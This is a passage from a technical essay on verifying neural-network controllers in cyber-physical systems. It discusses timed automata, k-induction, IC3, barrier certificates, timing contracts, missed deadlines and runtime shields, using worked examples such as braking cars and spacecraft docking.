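A large number of locations doesn't by itself rule out verification. IC3 handled the diesel generator's roughly 10³⁹ combinations of discrete values, but a fairly short formula described how those values changed. In a grid automaton, the guards come from a table with separate speed bounds for every cell, and a tool has to compute the table before the checker can use it. If bounding the network took 1 ms per cell, the table would take 17 minutes for 10⁶ cells and 32 years for 10¹². Premise 2 therefore can't be used to defend Premise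 4 here, because this time is spent before induction starts.

A smaller network would make each of these computations faster. *Abstraction-based Safety Analysis of Linear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Lal and Prabhakar, 2023) merges neurons in the same layer and replaces their weights with intervals that contain the original ones. For example, two neurons with incoming weights 0.9 and 1.1 become one neuron whose weight can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1. The smaller network over-approximates the original. Using it reduces the work per cell but not the number of cells.

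### Networks that describe the plant

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, use a ReLU network to choose the cells. They train it to approximate the plant's differential equation x′ = f(x), and then prove that its error never exceeds some bound ε in the relevant part of the state space. The plant's behaviours are then all contained in

x′ = N(x) + d,  with d no larger than ε

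where N is the network and d can change at any time. The proof is short. Along any real trajectory, take d to be the difference between f(x) and N(x). This difference is never larger than ε, so the trajectory also satisfies the new equation.

A solver checks the error bound by searching for a state where the error exceeds ε. If it finds one, this state and others near it become new training examples, and the procedure starts again. If no such state exists, the bound is proved.

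Each activation pattern of the network defines a cell, in which the motion follows an affine equation plus the error d. Training can therefore put small cells where the plant's behaviour changes quickly and large ones elsewhere. On six small models, networks of 10 to 28 neurons produced only 6 to 32 cells. Abate and colleagues note that tools for models built from such cells rarely handle more than about a hundred of them.

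The complete procedure took 19 to 308 s for time horizons of 1 to 2 s. Flow*, an established flowpipe tool, was faster on a jet engine model (1.3 s instead of 215 s) but could not verify four of the six models. Three of these failures probably occurred because the equations contain root functions, whose slope becomes infinite at zero. The method's main limit is again scale, since proving the error bound takes a great deal of computation for plants with many variables.

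The result is a hybrid automaton but not a timed one, because its variables' rates still depend on their values. Clock regions therefore don't apply to it, and Abate and colleagues verify it by computing flowpipes with the tool SpaceEx. We could turn it into a timed automaton by replacing each affine equation with bounds on the speed in its cell. But the cells can be large because the affine equations describe the motion well. Speed bounds alone would usually be loose in a large cell, so we would have to divide it again.

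### Spiking networks as timed automata

Spiking networks seem better suited to timed automata because their neurons send each other short pulses whose timing carries information. *Formal Validation of Neural Networks as Timed Automata* (De Maria, Di Giusto and Ciatto, 2017) models each neuron as a timed automaton that collects incoming pulses for a fixed period, then adds them to what remains of its previous potential, which decays over time. If the total exceeds a threshold, the neuron sends a pulse to the neurons connected to it. Otherwise, it starts another period.

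For example, suppose half of the potential remains after each period, every period brings a pulse of strength 0.6, and the threshold is 1. The potential is 0.6 after the first period, 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 after the second and 0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05 after the third, when the neuron fires. A clock can easily measure the length of the period, but it can't hold the potential, because a timed automaton can't halve a clock's value. The model has to store the potential as a discrete variable. If each potential had 100 possible values, ten neurons would have 10²⁰ combinations. Time can also be discrete, and *Spiking Neural Networks modelled as Timed Automata* (2018) treats it as a sequence of separate instants.

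*Model based verification of spiking neural networks in cyber physical systems* comes closest to the hope behind Premise 3. It translates any spiking neuron into a network of timed automata and verifies all 20 firing patterns of a detailed model of biological neurons. It also applies the translation to two spiking controllers, one of which makes a car follow another. It uses both ordinary model checking and statistical verification, which can't prove safety because it estimates from random runs how likely a property is to hold. Even with an exact timed automaton for the controller, the cars' distances and speeds would still have to be approximated.

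Newer work on spiking networks has mostly used other models. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification*, Yao, De Maria and De Simone (2025) use probabilistic model checking, and expect formal verification to work for medium-sized networks and testing for large ones. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) reviews this approach and the earlier timed automata, and describes state explosion as a limitation of both. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine a neural controller and its plant in a timed automaton.

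Engineers often train an ordinary network first and then convert it into a spiking one, so one could try to verify an ordinary controller through its spiking version. *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification* (2024) warns that the conversion doesn't guarantee safety. It adjusts the spiking network's running time until the outputs provably stay within a safe range, and proves this with mixed-integer programming instead of timed automata. A proof about the spiking controller would apply to the original only if the difference between their outputs were strictly bounded. Mean squared error, a common measure of how well the conversion worked, is an average, so it can be small even if the outputs differ greatly in a rare situation.

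## Induction without clock regions

A timed automaton that models the whole loop is usually too large or too loose, but k-induction and IC3 can also work on the loop directly, with speeds and distances as real-valued variables. Their proofs are still valid because the definition of an inductive invariant doesn't involve clock regions. Without a finite bisimulation, however, the search may never end.

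### A search that never ends

One neuron is enough to show the problem. Suppose the plant obeys x′ = u, and once a second the network sets

u = max(0, x − 1)

Let x start between 0 and 1/2, and call a state bad if x is above 2. The neuron is off for x up to 1, so x never changes from its starting value and the loop is safe. When x is above 1, the next sample is 2x − 1, so the distance from 1 doubles every second.

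No run reaches a state above 1, but the inductive step of k-induction can start from any good state. For k = 3, it can start at 1.1875 and continue to 1.375, 1.75 and 2.5. The first three states are good and the fourth is bad, so the proof fails. Starting closer to 1 gives a longer path to a bad state, so the proof fails for every k. In a timed automaton, no such path would exist for large enough k, because its states must lie in different clock regions and there are finitely many regions. Here, states above 1 can take arbitrarily many steps to become bad, so grouping them by number of steps gives infinitely many classes.

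IC3 has a similar problem. The solver may return x = 1.6, which leads to a bad state. Excluding one value at a time fails, as it did for clocks. IC3 could instead exclude every state that leads to a bad one in a single step, which is everything above 1.5. But states above 1.25 lead to states above 1.5, states above 1.125 lead to states above 1.25, and so on, so the bounds approach 1 but never reach it.

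Yet x ≤ 1 is an inductive invariant, and we could check it in a single step. As with the tent map, the invariant exists even though a finite bisimulation does not. The difficulty is getting the algorithm to find the invariant.

### Copies of the network

A network verifier checks whether any input within certain limits makes the network's output meet a certain condition. To put k-induction in this form, a tool places several copies of the network side by side and adds constraints that link each copy's command, through the plant model, to the next copy's inputs. The inductive step needs k copies if the property concerns the plant's state, and k + 1 if it concerns the commands, because the last state then needs a copy too.

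A car with two neurons shows why larger values of k can help. Let x be the deviation from the desired gap in metres and v its rate of change. Once a second, the network sets the acceleration

u = max(0, −x/2 − v) − max(0, x/2 + v)

which equals −x/2 − v. The next sample of x is x + v + u/2 = 3x/4 + v/2, and the next rate is v + u = −x/2. Both x and v start between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that no sample of x is ever more than 1.25 m from zero.

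The proof fails for k = 1 because the property doesn't limit v. The state x = 1, v = 5 is good, but the next deviation is 3.25 m. With k = 2, we can express v through two successive samples, which gives

x₂ = 3x₁/4 − x₀/4

If x₀ and x₁ are both within 1.25 m of zero, then so is x₂. The base case also holds, since the first step from the initial states leads to at most 3/4 + 1/2 = 1.25 m. Two consecutive samples within this bound limit how fast the gap can be changing, which a single sample does not.

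A trained network would only approximate this formula. Suppose its command can be off by up to 0.4 m/s² and the limit is relaxed to 1.5 m. The proof with k = 2 then fails, because the errors can add 0.4 m to x₂. With k = 3, the same substitution gives x₃ = (5x₁ − 3x₀)/16 plus an error of at most 0.7 m. So x₃ is at most 0.75 + 0.7 = 1.45 m, which is within the limit, and the proof works again.

A larger k makes the query larger. For a property of the commands with k = 5, the formula for the 100-neuron cruise-control network contains 600 neurons, which have about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ conceivable on-off patterns. In the worst case, a verifier's running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

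### Two proofs that did not hold up

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) applied k-induction to learned controllers with a tool called whiRL 2.0. Its main example was Aurora, a network that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Aurora has 48 hidden neurons, and its 30 inputs are three statistics for each of the last ten rate changes. The sign of its output determines whether the rate goes up or down.

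Their properties for Aurora require the right action to happen eventually. For this kind of property, k-induction checks for k states in a row without the desired action. If no such sequence exists, the action happens at least once in every k steps, and the proof doesn't need a base case.

The tool assumes very little about the plant. Internet statistics can take any values in a given range, and successive inputs only have to match where their histories overlap. The overlap helps a great deal because it reduces the number of independent inputs to five copies of the neural network from 150 to 42.

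Amir and colleagues used k-induction to prove two properties of Aurora. They proved with k = 2, in a few seconds, that Aurora eventually raises its rate if network conditions stay excellent. Proving that it eventually lowers its rate if it keeps losing packets took k = 5 and about 4.5 hours. They also applied k-induction to Pensieve, a network that chooses the resolution of streamed video, and proved with k = 1, in about 20 minutes, that it lowers the resolution in time when downloads are slow.

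Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, rechecked Aurora with their tool Reinfier, which can use several network verifiers. They found that the property whose reported proof took 4.5 hours is false. The developers of whiRL confirmed the mistake, which Yang and colleagues attribute to an incorrect encoding of the property. Yang and colleagues also list the other Aurora property as false and attribute the same verdict to whiRL, although Amir and colleagues had reported a proof of it.

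Reinfier also searched for conditions under which Aurora does lower its rate. The original property applied when the computer sent data at least twice as fast as it arrived. With this ratio capped at 100, the property held only when the ratio was always above about 50, so that at most 2% of the data got through. This fits Amir and colleagues' observation that some versions of Aurora failed to lower their rate only when the highest ratio in the recent history was at least twice the lowest.

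The Aurora results are therefore poor evidence that k-induction works on neural controllers. They also show that if a formula accidentally leaves out some real behaviour, the verifier can correctly report that the formula has no solution even though the property is false.

### Designing a spacecraft controller for the proof

Spacecraft docking is a harder test because the plant has real dynamics. No tool solved this benchmark in the 2026 competition. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) gives two reasons why induction is difficult here. First, docking takes at least 50 steps on average, so a formula covering a whole approach would need at least 50 copies of the network. Second, the spacecraft often flies in spirals, which makes it hard to find a property that every step preserves.

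In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) made the proof easier by changing the controller and the task. They reduced both hidden layers from 256 neurons to 20 and replaced tanh with ReLU. The spacecraft started within 5 m of its target instead of 150 m. They replaced the circular docking region with a smaller square inside it, whose straight edges are easier for a verifier to handle. They also rewarded the network for reducing the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances, because their induction proof uses this sum.

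With these changes, k-induction proved that the spacecraft eventually docks. The forward and backward reachability methods that were also tried gave no useful guarantee. This is better evidence for k-induction than the Aurora result, but it covers only a small network and short distances. The proof also leaves out the speed limit, the requirement that the tools in the competition failed on.

K-induction has not become a standard method for learned controllers since then. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues list no tool based on it and name scalability as the main bottleneck for any proof that covers many steps. They also point out that such proofs have no standard benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell whether a method is improving.

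### What could replace regions in IC3

IC3 would avoid the growing formulas, because each of its queries needs only one or two copies of the network. But each query is a network verification problem that can be slow on its own. A proof that needed 10,000 one-second queries would take almost three hours. IC3 also needs a replacement for clock regions.

IC3 can group states by a fixed list of predicates, as nuXmv does for timed automata. For the one-neuron loop, we can take the predicates x ≤ 1/2 and x ≤ 2 from the problem. When the solver returns x = 1.6, IC3 considers the whole class of states with 1/2 < x ≤ 2. No initial state leads into this class, so IC3 can exclude all of it. The remaining states, x ≤ 1/2, form an inductive invariant, which completes the proof after one counterexample.

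The search may end with a spurious counterexample, as with any finite partition that isn't a bisimulation. Suppose the list contained x ≤ 1.2 instead of x ≤ 1/2. The initial states would then be in the same class as 1.15, which leads to 1.3 and eventually to a bad state. The tool would have to add another condition and try again, and it could keep adding unhelpful ones forever.

Polyhedra use the network's structure better. If the plant is piecewise linear, IC3 can compute all the states that lead to the bad set and have the same on-off pattern as the given state, then exclude that whole polyhedron. For x = 1.6, this excludes everything above 1.5. The calculation is exact, but it produces the same endless sequence as before, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125, and so on.

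Interpolants can skip such a sequence. In the example, any condition x ≤ c with c from 1/2 to 1.5 is an interpolant between the initial states and those that lead directly to a bad state. If c is at most 1, the proof is complete; otherwise the search continues. Success therefore depends on which interpolant the solver returns. Network verifiers would also need to be extended to produce interpolants, because they usually return only a counterexample or the verdict that none exists.

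Published experiments with IC3 on a neural control loop are hard to find. Neither Marzari and colleagues nor the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* describes one in its account of verification methods, so it is an open question whether any of these replacements would work on a realistic network.

WhiRL 2.0 contains a simpler search. The user chooses a condition with an adjustable bound, and the tool uses binary search to find where the condition changes from false to provable. For example, Aurora should not lower its rate when network conditions are excellent, but it sometimes does, and the tool computed a limit on how much it can lower the rate. This took a few seconds because each query contained one copy of the neural network. But the result describes a single decision, so someone still has to combine such facts into an invariant for the whole loop.

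### A certificate for the two-neuron car

Instead of building an invariant piece by piece, we can propose a complete one and check it. A barrier certificate is a function E of the plant's state with three properties:

- E ≤ 0 in every initial state.
- E > 0 in every bad state.
- E never increases from one step to the next.

The states with E ≤ 0 then form an inductive invariant. For the two-neuron car, let a state be bad if x is more than 3 m from zero, and take

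E = x² + 1.5xv + v² − 3.5

On the initial states, E is largest at x = v = 1, where it is zero. For a given x, the first three terms are smallest when v = −0.75x, which leaves 0.4375x². This exceeds 3.5 when |x| is more than 2.83 m, so E is positive in every bad state. Replacing x and v with their next values, 3x/4 + v/2 and −x/2, shrinks the first three terms to a quarter of their old value. E therefore never increases, so it stays at or below zero and the car is safe at every sample.

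The certificate also holds if the command differs from −x/2 − v by up to 0.66 m/s². E can then increase in some states, but it never rises above zero. We could therefore use a much larger network and a verifier to check whether its command stays within 0.66 m/s² of the formula wherever x and v are both within 2.83 of zero. This query contains one copy of the network and needs no grid. For a plant with six variables, a quadratic certificate has 28 coefficients, whereas even a coarse grid has a million cells.

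However, this certificate only proves a limit of 2.83 m, while k-induction proved 1.25 m for the same car. A k-inductive barrier certificate combines the two methods. E may increase from time to time, as long as its first k values are at most zero and k such values in a row are always followed by another. The earlier proof has this form, with k = 2 and

E = |x| − 1.25

From x = v = 1, this function rises from −0.25 to 0 in the first second, which an ordinary barrier certificate could not do. So a simpler function can be enough, but the query again contains several copies of the network.

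Both proofs cover only the sampling instants. From x = v = 1, the deviation reaches 1.33 m after two thirds of a second and is back at 1.25 m by the next sample. A complete proof would also have to enclose the motion between samples, as flowpipe tools do.

### Invariants from training and simulation

The quadratic certificate was easy to find because the car's controller is really a linear formula. For other controllers, a common approach is to train a second network to serve as E, with a penalty for each sampled state that violates a condition. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* explains that the result may be invalid, either because no network of the chosen size meets the conditions or because the violations lie between the samples. A solver therefore has to search the whole state space for violations and add them to the training data, as in Abate and colleagues'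 neural abstractions.

If the solver finds no violation, the certificate is a proof regardless of how the candidate was produced, so a language model could propose the function instead of a training procedure. Better proposals would mean fewer rounds, but each check would be as hard as before, because the query contains the controller and two copies of the certificate network, one for the state before the step and one for the state after. Marzari and colleagues likewise write that such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden".

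Mandal and colleagues report that the approach produced a provably safe docking controller. The certificates cover a limited range of properties, mainly that a system stays in a safe set or settles at a target, but the robotics survey rates them as the most scalable of the main approaches to proving a controller correct before it is used.

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, avoided verifying the network at all. They used it as a model for a much simpler program and proved that the program is safe. In one example, a controller has to balance a pendulum that starts within 20 degrees of upright. The program computes the control input from the angle η and the angular velocity ω:

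−12.05η − 5.87ω

A solver found a polynomial barrier certificate proving that the pendulum never tilts by 90 degrees under this program. The network still controls the pendulum, but a monitor predicts the next state at every step. If that state would lie outside the invariant, the monitor replaces the network's command with the program's. The monitor never intervened in simulations of the pendulum, and across the experiments monitoring typically added a few percent to the running time. The guarantee therefore applies to the network and the monitor together, and the network on its own may still be unsafe.

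Induction can also be applied over stretches longer than a single control step. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) divided racetracks for a small autonomous car into five kinds of segment: straight sections, ordinary left and right turns, and sharp left and right turns. They trained a separate network for each kind and another to recognise the current segment from 1,081 laser measurements.

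The proof needs an entry region and an exit region for each kind of segment. An algorithm uses simulated runs to collect states that lead to a crash and pairs of states where the first leads to the second. It then proposes box-shaped regions that fit these examples. A flowpipe tool checks that every car that starts in the entry region reaches the exit region without a crash, even if the recognition network makes mistakes. Each exit region must also lead into the entry region of every possible next segment.

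Ivanov and colleagues completed this proof for all five kinds, so the car is safe on a track of any length built from them. Each flowpipe covers only one segment, which keeps its errors small, and induction extends the result to the whole track. This works because a track has natural places to divide it. For cruise control, someone would first have to find regions that the car reliably returns to.

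### When the model is wrong

These proofs all depend on the plant model. Marzari and colleagues note that most methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, while real systems have disturbances and change over time. Some model errors fit within a margin, such as the 0.66 m/s² in the car example, but others completely change the behaviour of the control loop.

The two-neuron car is safe for all time if each command takes effect at the moment of the reading. If the network instead needs the whole second to compute each command, the command takes effect one sample late. From x = v = 1, with no acceleration during the first second, the deviation is 2 m after one second and 2.25 m after two. The car then overshoots to −4.1 m after five seconds and is 7 m from the desired gap after eight, and the oscillation keeps growing. Both proofs are still correct for the model they use, but that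 model omits the delay.

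## Using clock regions for the timing alone

With a constant delay, the two-neuron car's oscillation dies out if the delay is below about 0.56 s and grows if it is above that. A safety proof for this car therefore needs an upper limit on the delay, which depends on the car's computer.

Timed automata are well suited to proving such limits, which suggests a narrower use of clock regions. A timed automaton models the scheduler, the network's computation time, missed deadlines, switches between operating modes, and watchdogs, while another method, such as a flowpipe tool, handles the plant and the network. Premise 3 then has to hold only for the timing, whose variables are clocks. The plant and the network remain as hard to verify as before, or somewhat harder, because the proof has to cover a range of timings.

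### Timing contracts

The two analyses need a shared statement about timing, such as "a new command arrives every 80 to 120 ms". Derler, Lee and colleagues proposed contracts of this kind between control engineers and software engineers in *Cyber-physical system design contracts* (2013). The control engineers design a controller that works for every timing the contract allows, and the software engineers make sure the program keeps to the contract.

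Al Khatib, Girard and Dang (2018), in *Timing Contracts for Multi-Core Embedded Control Systems*, write a contract as four numbers: the shortest and longest delay between a reading and its command, and the shortest and longest time between readings. These numbers can express or enclose four common arrangements:

| Contract | When the controller reads the plant | When the new command takes effect |
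| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero execution time | At a fixed period | At the moment of the reading |
| Logical execution time | At a fixed period | At the next reading |
| Deadline execution time | At a fixed period | At any time up to a deadline |
| Timing tolerance | Close to a nominal time | Close to a nominal delay |

Most of the competition's benchmarks specify a control period but no delay, which amounts to assuming zero execution time. Al Khatib and colleagues say this is hardly achievable in practice, because computation always takes some time.

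Safety follows from two proofs. A timed-automata checker proves that every run of the timing model satisfies the contract. A plant verifier proves that the network and the plant never reach a bad state under any timing that satisfies the contract. The real system's timing is a run of the model, so it satisfies the contract, and the system therefore never reaches a bad state.

For this to be sound, the timing model must contain every timing the real hardware can produce, whatever the plant does. Suppose the model assumes that a collision alarm rarely interrupts the processor because the car keeps its distance. The timing proof then relies on the car's safety, which is itself proved from the timing. Induction over the control periods can repair this circular argument. The timing in each period may depend on what the plant did earlier, and the plant's motion may depend on the timing so far.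 If both guarantees hold at the start and each period preserves them, they hold in every period. *Contracts for System Design* develops a general theory of contracts and applies it to timing and scheduling in car software.

A contract also discards information. It may allow a delay of 20 ms to follow one of 80 ms even if the real computer never changes speed so abruptly. The proof remains valid, but the plant verifier may report spurious counterexamples.

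### The same controller with different timing

The single-pendulum benchmark in the 2026 competition shows that timing can change the verification result. A network controls a pendulum by updating the torque every 0.05 s. The pendulum starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians from upright, and its angle must be between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 s to 1 s. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each proved this in under 5 s. Immrax, which lets the network react continuously, found that a run from the upper corner of the initial set doesn't get below 1 radian by 0.5 s. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difference to the timing assumption. So a proof for one timing doesn't establish that the requirement holds under another, even one with faster reactions.

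CartPole shows how timing affects the difficulty of a proof. A controller with a latency of 0.02 s balances a pole on a moving cart, taking 500 control steps over 10 s. From 8 s to 10 s, the position, the angle and the angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero. Only CORA verified this requirement, in 227 s, and only with each initial range reduced to 40% of its original size. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high control frequency makes the enclosures too loose for most tools.

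ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, measured this effect on an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering angle. The analysis divides the plant's state space into 16,384 cells and computes which cells can follow which. It then looks for the cells from which the aircraft provably stays on the runway:

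| Control frequency | Cells verified as safe |
| --- | --- |
| 1 Hz | 90% |
| 2 Hz | 89% |
| 10 Hz | 76% |
| 100 Hz | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |

A faster controller usually steers better, so the loss comes from the proof method. After every step, the analysis replaces the exact set of states with whole cells, which adds states that the aircraft can't reach.

Suppose the aircraft approaches the centre line at 0.5 m/s and the cells are 0.1 m wide. With one step per second, positions between 0.9 and 1.0 m become positions between 0.4 and 0.5 m, and the analysis moves the aircraft by five cells. With a hundred steps per second, the first step leads to positions between 0.895 and 0.995 m. Some of these are still in the original cell, so the analysis has to keep that cell after this step and every later one, and it can never rule out that the aircraft stays where it is. If the aircraft might also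 drift outwards by a millimetre per step, the analysis would add a whole cell on the outer side at each step, which amounts to 10 m per second.

The result for continuous control comes from a new method that replaces the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error, so that a flowpipe tool can follow the motion without stopping at every control step. However, network verifiers could neither confirm nor refute the error bounds for about 80% of the cells, so the percentages are not fully proved. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues point out that real systems run neither continuously nor at a perfectly fixed frequency. A timing contract describes this intermediate case of variable frequencies, which they leave to future work.

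### A network on a shared processor

Suppose a car's controller takes a reading every 100 ms, and its network needs 20 to 60 ms to compute a command. A second program uses the same processor for up to 20 ms at a time and can't be interrupted, but if the network is waiting, it always runs next. How old can a reading be when its command takes effect?

We can answer this with two clocks, as in the automata of Al Khatib and colleagues. Clock c measures the time since the reading and clock k the time since the network started computing:

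| Location | Invariant | Event that ends it | Guard | Clock reset | Next location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting | c ≤ 20 | The network starts | none | k | Computing |
| Computing | k ≤ 60 | The network finishes | k ≥ 20 | none | Done |
| Done | c ≤ 100 | The next reading | c = 100 | c | Waiting |

All the constants are multiples of 20 ms, so we can use 20 ms as the unit of time. The largest constants are then 5 for c and 3 for k, which gives 126 clock regions.

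A checker needs only a few zones. When the network starts, k is 0 and c is between 0 and 20. Both clocks run at the same rate, so the states in Computing satisfy

0 ≤ k ≤ 60,  0 ≤ c − k ≤ 20

The network can finish once k is at least 20. When it finishes, c = k + (c − k) is between 20 and 80, so every command takes effect 20 to 80 ms after its reading. The network always finishes before the next reading.

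This doesn't satisfy the contract that a new command arrives every 80 to 120 ms. If one command is delayed by 80 ms and the next by 20 ms, they arrive only 40 ms apart. If the delays are reversed, they arrive 160 ms apart. The software can fix this by holding early commands until c = 60. All delays then lie between 60 and 80 ms, and successive commands arrive 80 to 120 ms apart.

Holding every command until c = 100 would make the delay exactly one period. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* uses this arrangement, so its plant analysis doesn't have to cover a range of delays. The drawback is that the commands are always based on older readings.

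### Passing the delay to the plant analysis

We can now apply the delay bound to the braking example from the beginning. The gap p closes at speed w, and the maximum braking rate is B. We assume that the network commands either full braking or no change of speed, and that delays are between 20 and 80 ms.

Suppose the network takes a reading and decides not to brake. Its next decision is based on a reading 100 ms later and takes effect up to 80 ms after that. The gap can therefore shrink for 180 ms before braking begins, and the remaining gap must still be larger than the braking distance:

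p > w²/(2B) + 0.18w

The network must command full braking at every reading where this condition fails. If it does, and the car starts with enough room, the car never crashes. With B = 5 m/s² and w = 10 m/s, the car needs a distance of 11.8 m instead of 10 m to leave the brakes off. This extra 1.8 m would be 1 m with no delay and 2 m with a constant delay of 100 ms.

The remaining question is whether a single copy of the network commands full braking for every p and w that violate the condition. A network verifier can check this without a clock or a model of the processor.

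Only the longest delay matters in this example. A controller that makes continual small corrections also depends on the shortest delay, so a flowpipe tool has to cover every moment at which the new command might replace the old one. In the cruise-control benchmark, suppose the command changes by 2 m/s² at an unknown moment within a 60 ms window. Because the car responds slowly, its true acceleration is uncertain by at most 0.23 m/s². This uncertainty is small, but every control period adds more.

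Existing work shows that plant analyses can include delays. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) models a neural collision-avoidance system with a delayed human response and shows that the system is safe. For plants that switch between a finite number of control laws, *Bounding Errors Due to Switching Delays in Incrementally Stable Switched Systems* (2017) bounds the difference between the system with delays and the same system without them. We can then verify the delay-free system with a safety margin at least as large as that bound. The method requires the plant to be incrementally stable, which roughly means that runs from different starting points converge when they follow the same sequence of control laws.

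### Finding a schedule

The worked example assumed a scheduling rule, but Al Khatib and colleagues used a tool to find one by treating scheduling as a timed game. The scheduler chooses when to take readings, start computations and apply commands, while its opponent chooses how long each computation takes within known limits. The scheduler loses if two controllers use the same processor at once.

Their first example has two controllers with linear plants on one processor. One contract allows delays of 0.1 to 0.35 s and periods of 0.3 to 0.85 s. The other allows delays of 0.2 to 0.6 s and periods of 0.8 to 1.15 s. Verifying that each plant settles at its target under its contract took 1.96 and 1.5 s, and the game solver UPPAAL-TIGA then found a schedule in 1.37 s. In a second example with three controllers, no schedule exists on one processor, even for two of the controllers. With two processors,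 the solver found a schedule in 10 s.

The stability proof starts with a set of plant states around the target and encloses every state the plant can reach by the next reading, for all permitted delays and periods. It repeats this until an enclosure fits inside a smaller copy of an earlier one. Because the system is linear, scaling a set scales all the later sets equally, so the states must keep shrinking towards the target. This scaling argument fails for a neural controller, which may respond differently to a small error than to a large one. *Verification and Synthesis of Timing Contracts for Embedded Controllers* also computes timing contracts under which a given linear controller is stable.

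Al Khatib and colleagues don't cover preemption, where a more urgent task can interrupt a computation, and they note that adding it would not be trivial. The clock k in our example would have to stop during the interruption, making it a stopwatch, and reachability with even one stopwatch is undecidable in general. We can avoid this by letting k run and raising its limit. If interruptions take at most 20 ms in total, the invariant k ≤ 80 covers them.

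### Missed deadlines

A network that is usually fast enough may still miss occasional deadlines. Weakly-hard systems tolerate at most m missed deadlines in any K consecutive periods. *SAW* (2020) presents a tool that checks whether a system is safe under such a limit. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) studies stability under different ways of handling a miss. It also notes a mismatch between the guarantees real-time platforms can give and those control analyses can use. For instance, some analyses can only limit the number of consecutive misses.

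A common way to handle a miss is to discard the late result and keep the previous command. In the braking example, a single miss delays braking by another 100 ms. If two misses never happen in a row, the extra distance at 10 m/s grows from 1.8 to 2.8 m.

In other systems, the pattern of misses matters too. An automaton with three locations can enforce a limit of one miss in any three periods, because it only has to track whether the last miss was one period ago, two periods ago or earlier. Over 50 periods, this limit allows about 260 million patterns. After every period, a plant verifier can merge all plant states that belong to the same location, so it stores only three sets instead of following each pattern separately. Merging makes the enclosures looser, though, so the proof may fail where a separate analysis of each pattern would succeed.

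These methods were developed for controllers in general. Experiments that apply them to neural controllers are hard to find.

### When the plant's state decides the timing

Timing may not always be separable from plant state. To save network traffic, an event-triggered controller takes a new reading only when the plant has changed enough since the last one. The next reading time then depends on speeds and distances, so a model with only clocks doesn't seem to be enough.

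Adzkiya and Mazo (2016), in *Scheduling of Event-Triggered Networked Control Systems using Timed Game Automata*, show how to model this for linear systems. Their controller takes a new reading when

|change since the last reading|² ≥ σ · |current state|²

where σ is a fixed number. Doubling the plant's state doubles both the change and the current state, so the time of the next reading stays the same. The method therefore divides the state space into cones that start at the origin. Each cone becomes a location with one clock and two limits, the shortest and longest time to the next reading. A flowpipe computation determines which cones can follow. Sharifi Kolarijani, Mazo and Keviczky (2016), in *Timing Abstraction of Perturbed LTI systems with L2-based Event-Triggering Mechanism*, build a similar automaton for linear systems with disturbances.

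The number of cones grows exponentially with the number of plant variables, the same problem that made automata for the whole loop too large. *Scalable Traffic Models for Scheduling of Linear Periodic Event-Triggered Controllers* (Gleizer and Mazo, 2020) avoids this by grouping states by the time until the next reading. If the controller checks its condition every 10 ms, all states that lead to a reading after 60 ms form one location, those that lead to a reading after 70 ms another, and so on.

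The test used two chemical reactors with four plant variables each, sharing one communication channel. The next reading always came after 60 to 190 ms for one reactor and after 40 to 160 ms for the other, so the automata needed only 14 and 13 locations. Building them took 46.6 and 31.5 s. A solver then took 0.86 s to find a schedule that avoids conflicts by taking some readings early, which does not harm stability. However, many locations in these automata can follow each other, so the timing is hard to predict several readings ahead. The combined model also grows exponentially with the number of control loops.

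A neural controller would normally break the scaling property that the cones depend on. We could still use an ordinary contract such as "the next reading comes after 60 to 190 ms", provided it holds in every plant state. Such a contract separates timing from state again, but it can be too loose. Some states need a new reading after 60 ms, but the contract would allow the controller to wait 190 ms there, so the plant analysis might report a spurious counterexample.

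The objection is weaker for controllers that take readings at a fixed period, like those in the competition. Their networks also run the same layers for every input, so the computing time should depend little on the plant's state. If the plant's state triggers a change of operating mode, the timing model can allow that change at any moment. This over-approximates the system's behavior, so the timing proof remains valid. The plant's state has to be added to the automaton only if the over-approximation is too loose, and the number of locations then starts to grow again.

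### Shields and watchdogs

Timed automata can also be useful while the system is running. A shield replaces a controller's outputs when they would break a rule, much like the monitor in Zhu and colleagues' pendulum example. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced shields for learned controllers. Shields don't depend on how the network works, so its size doesn't matter.

*It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) builds shields for rules about timing, such as "once the light is on, it must stay on for 1 to 5 time units". Each rule is written as a timed automaton, and UPPAAL-TIGA computes which actions keep the system within the rule, whatever happens next. One kind of shield gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from. Another passes on the controller's outputs and intervenes only if an output is wrong or if waiting any longer would break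 the rule.

Handing control back from the shield afterwards can be harder, because the faulty controller's state is unknown. The method runs several models of possible faults in parallel and waits until all those that still fit the controller's behaviour give the same state. The number of models can grow exponentially, and for some systems no shield can guarantee recovery.

Bloem and colleagues tested a shield on a learned controller for a line of cars. The controller chose among three accelerations for every car behind the leader, and tried to keep the cars close together without letting any two come within 5 m of each other. The table shows the results for simulated runs of up to 2,000 time units. Higher rewards mean better performance:

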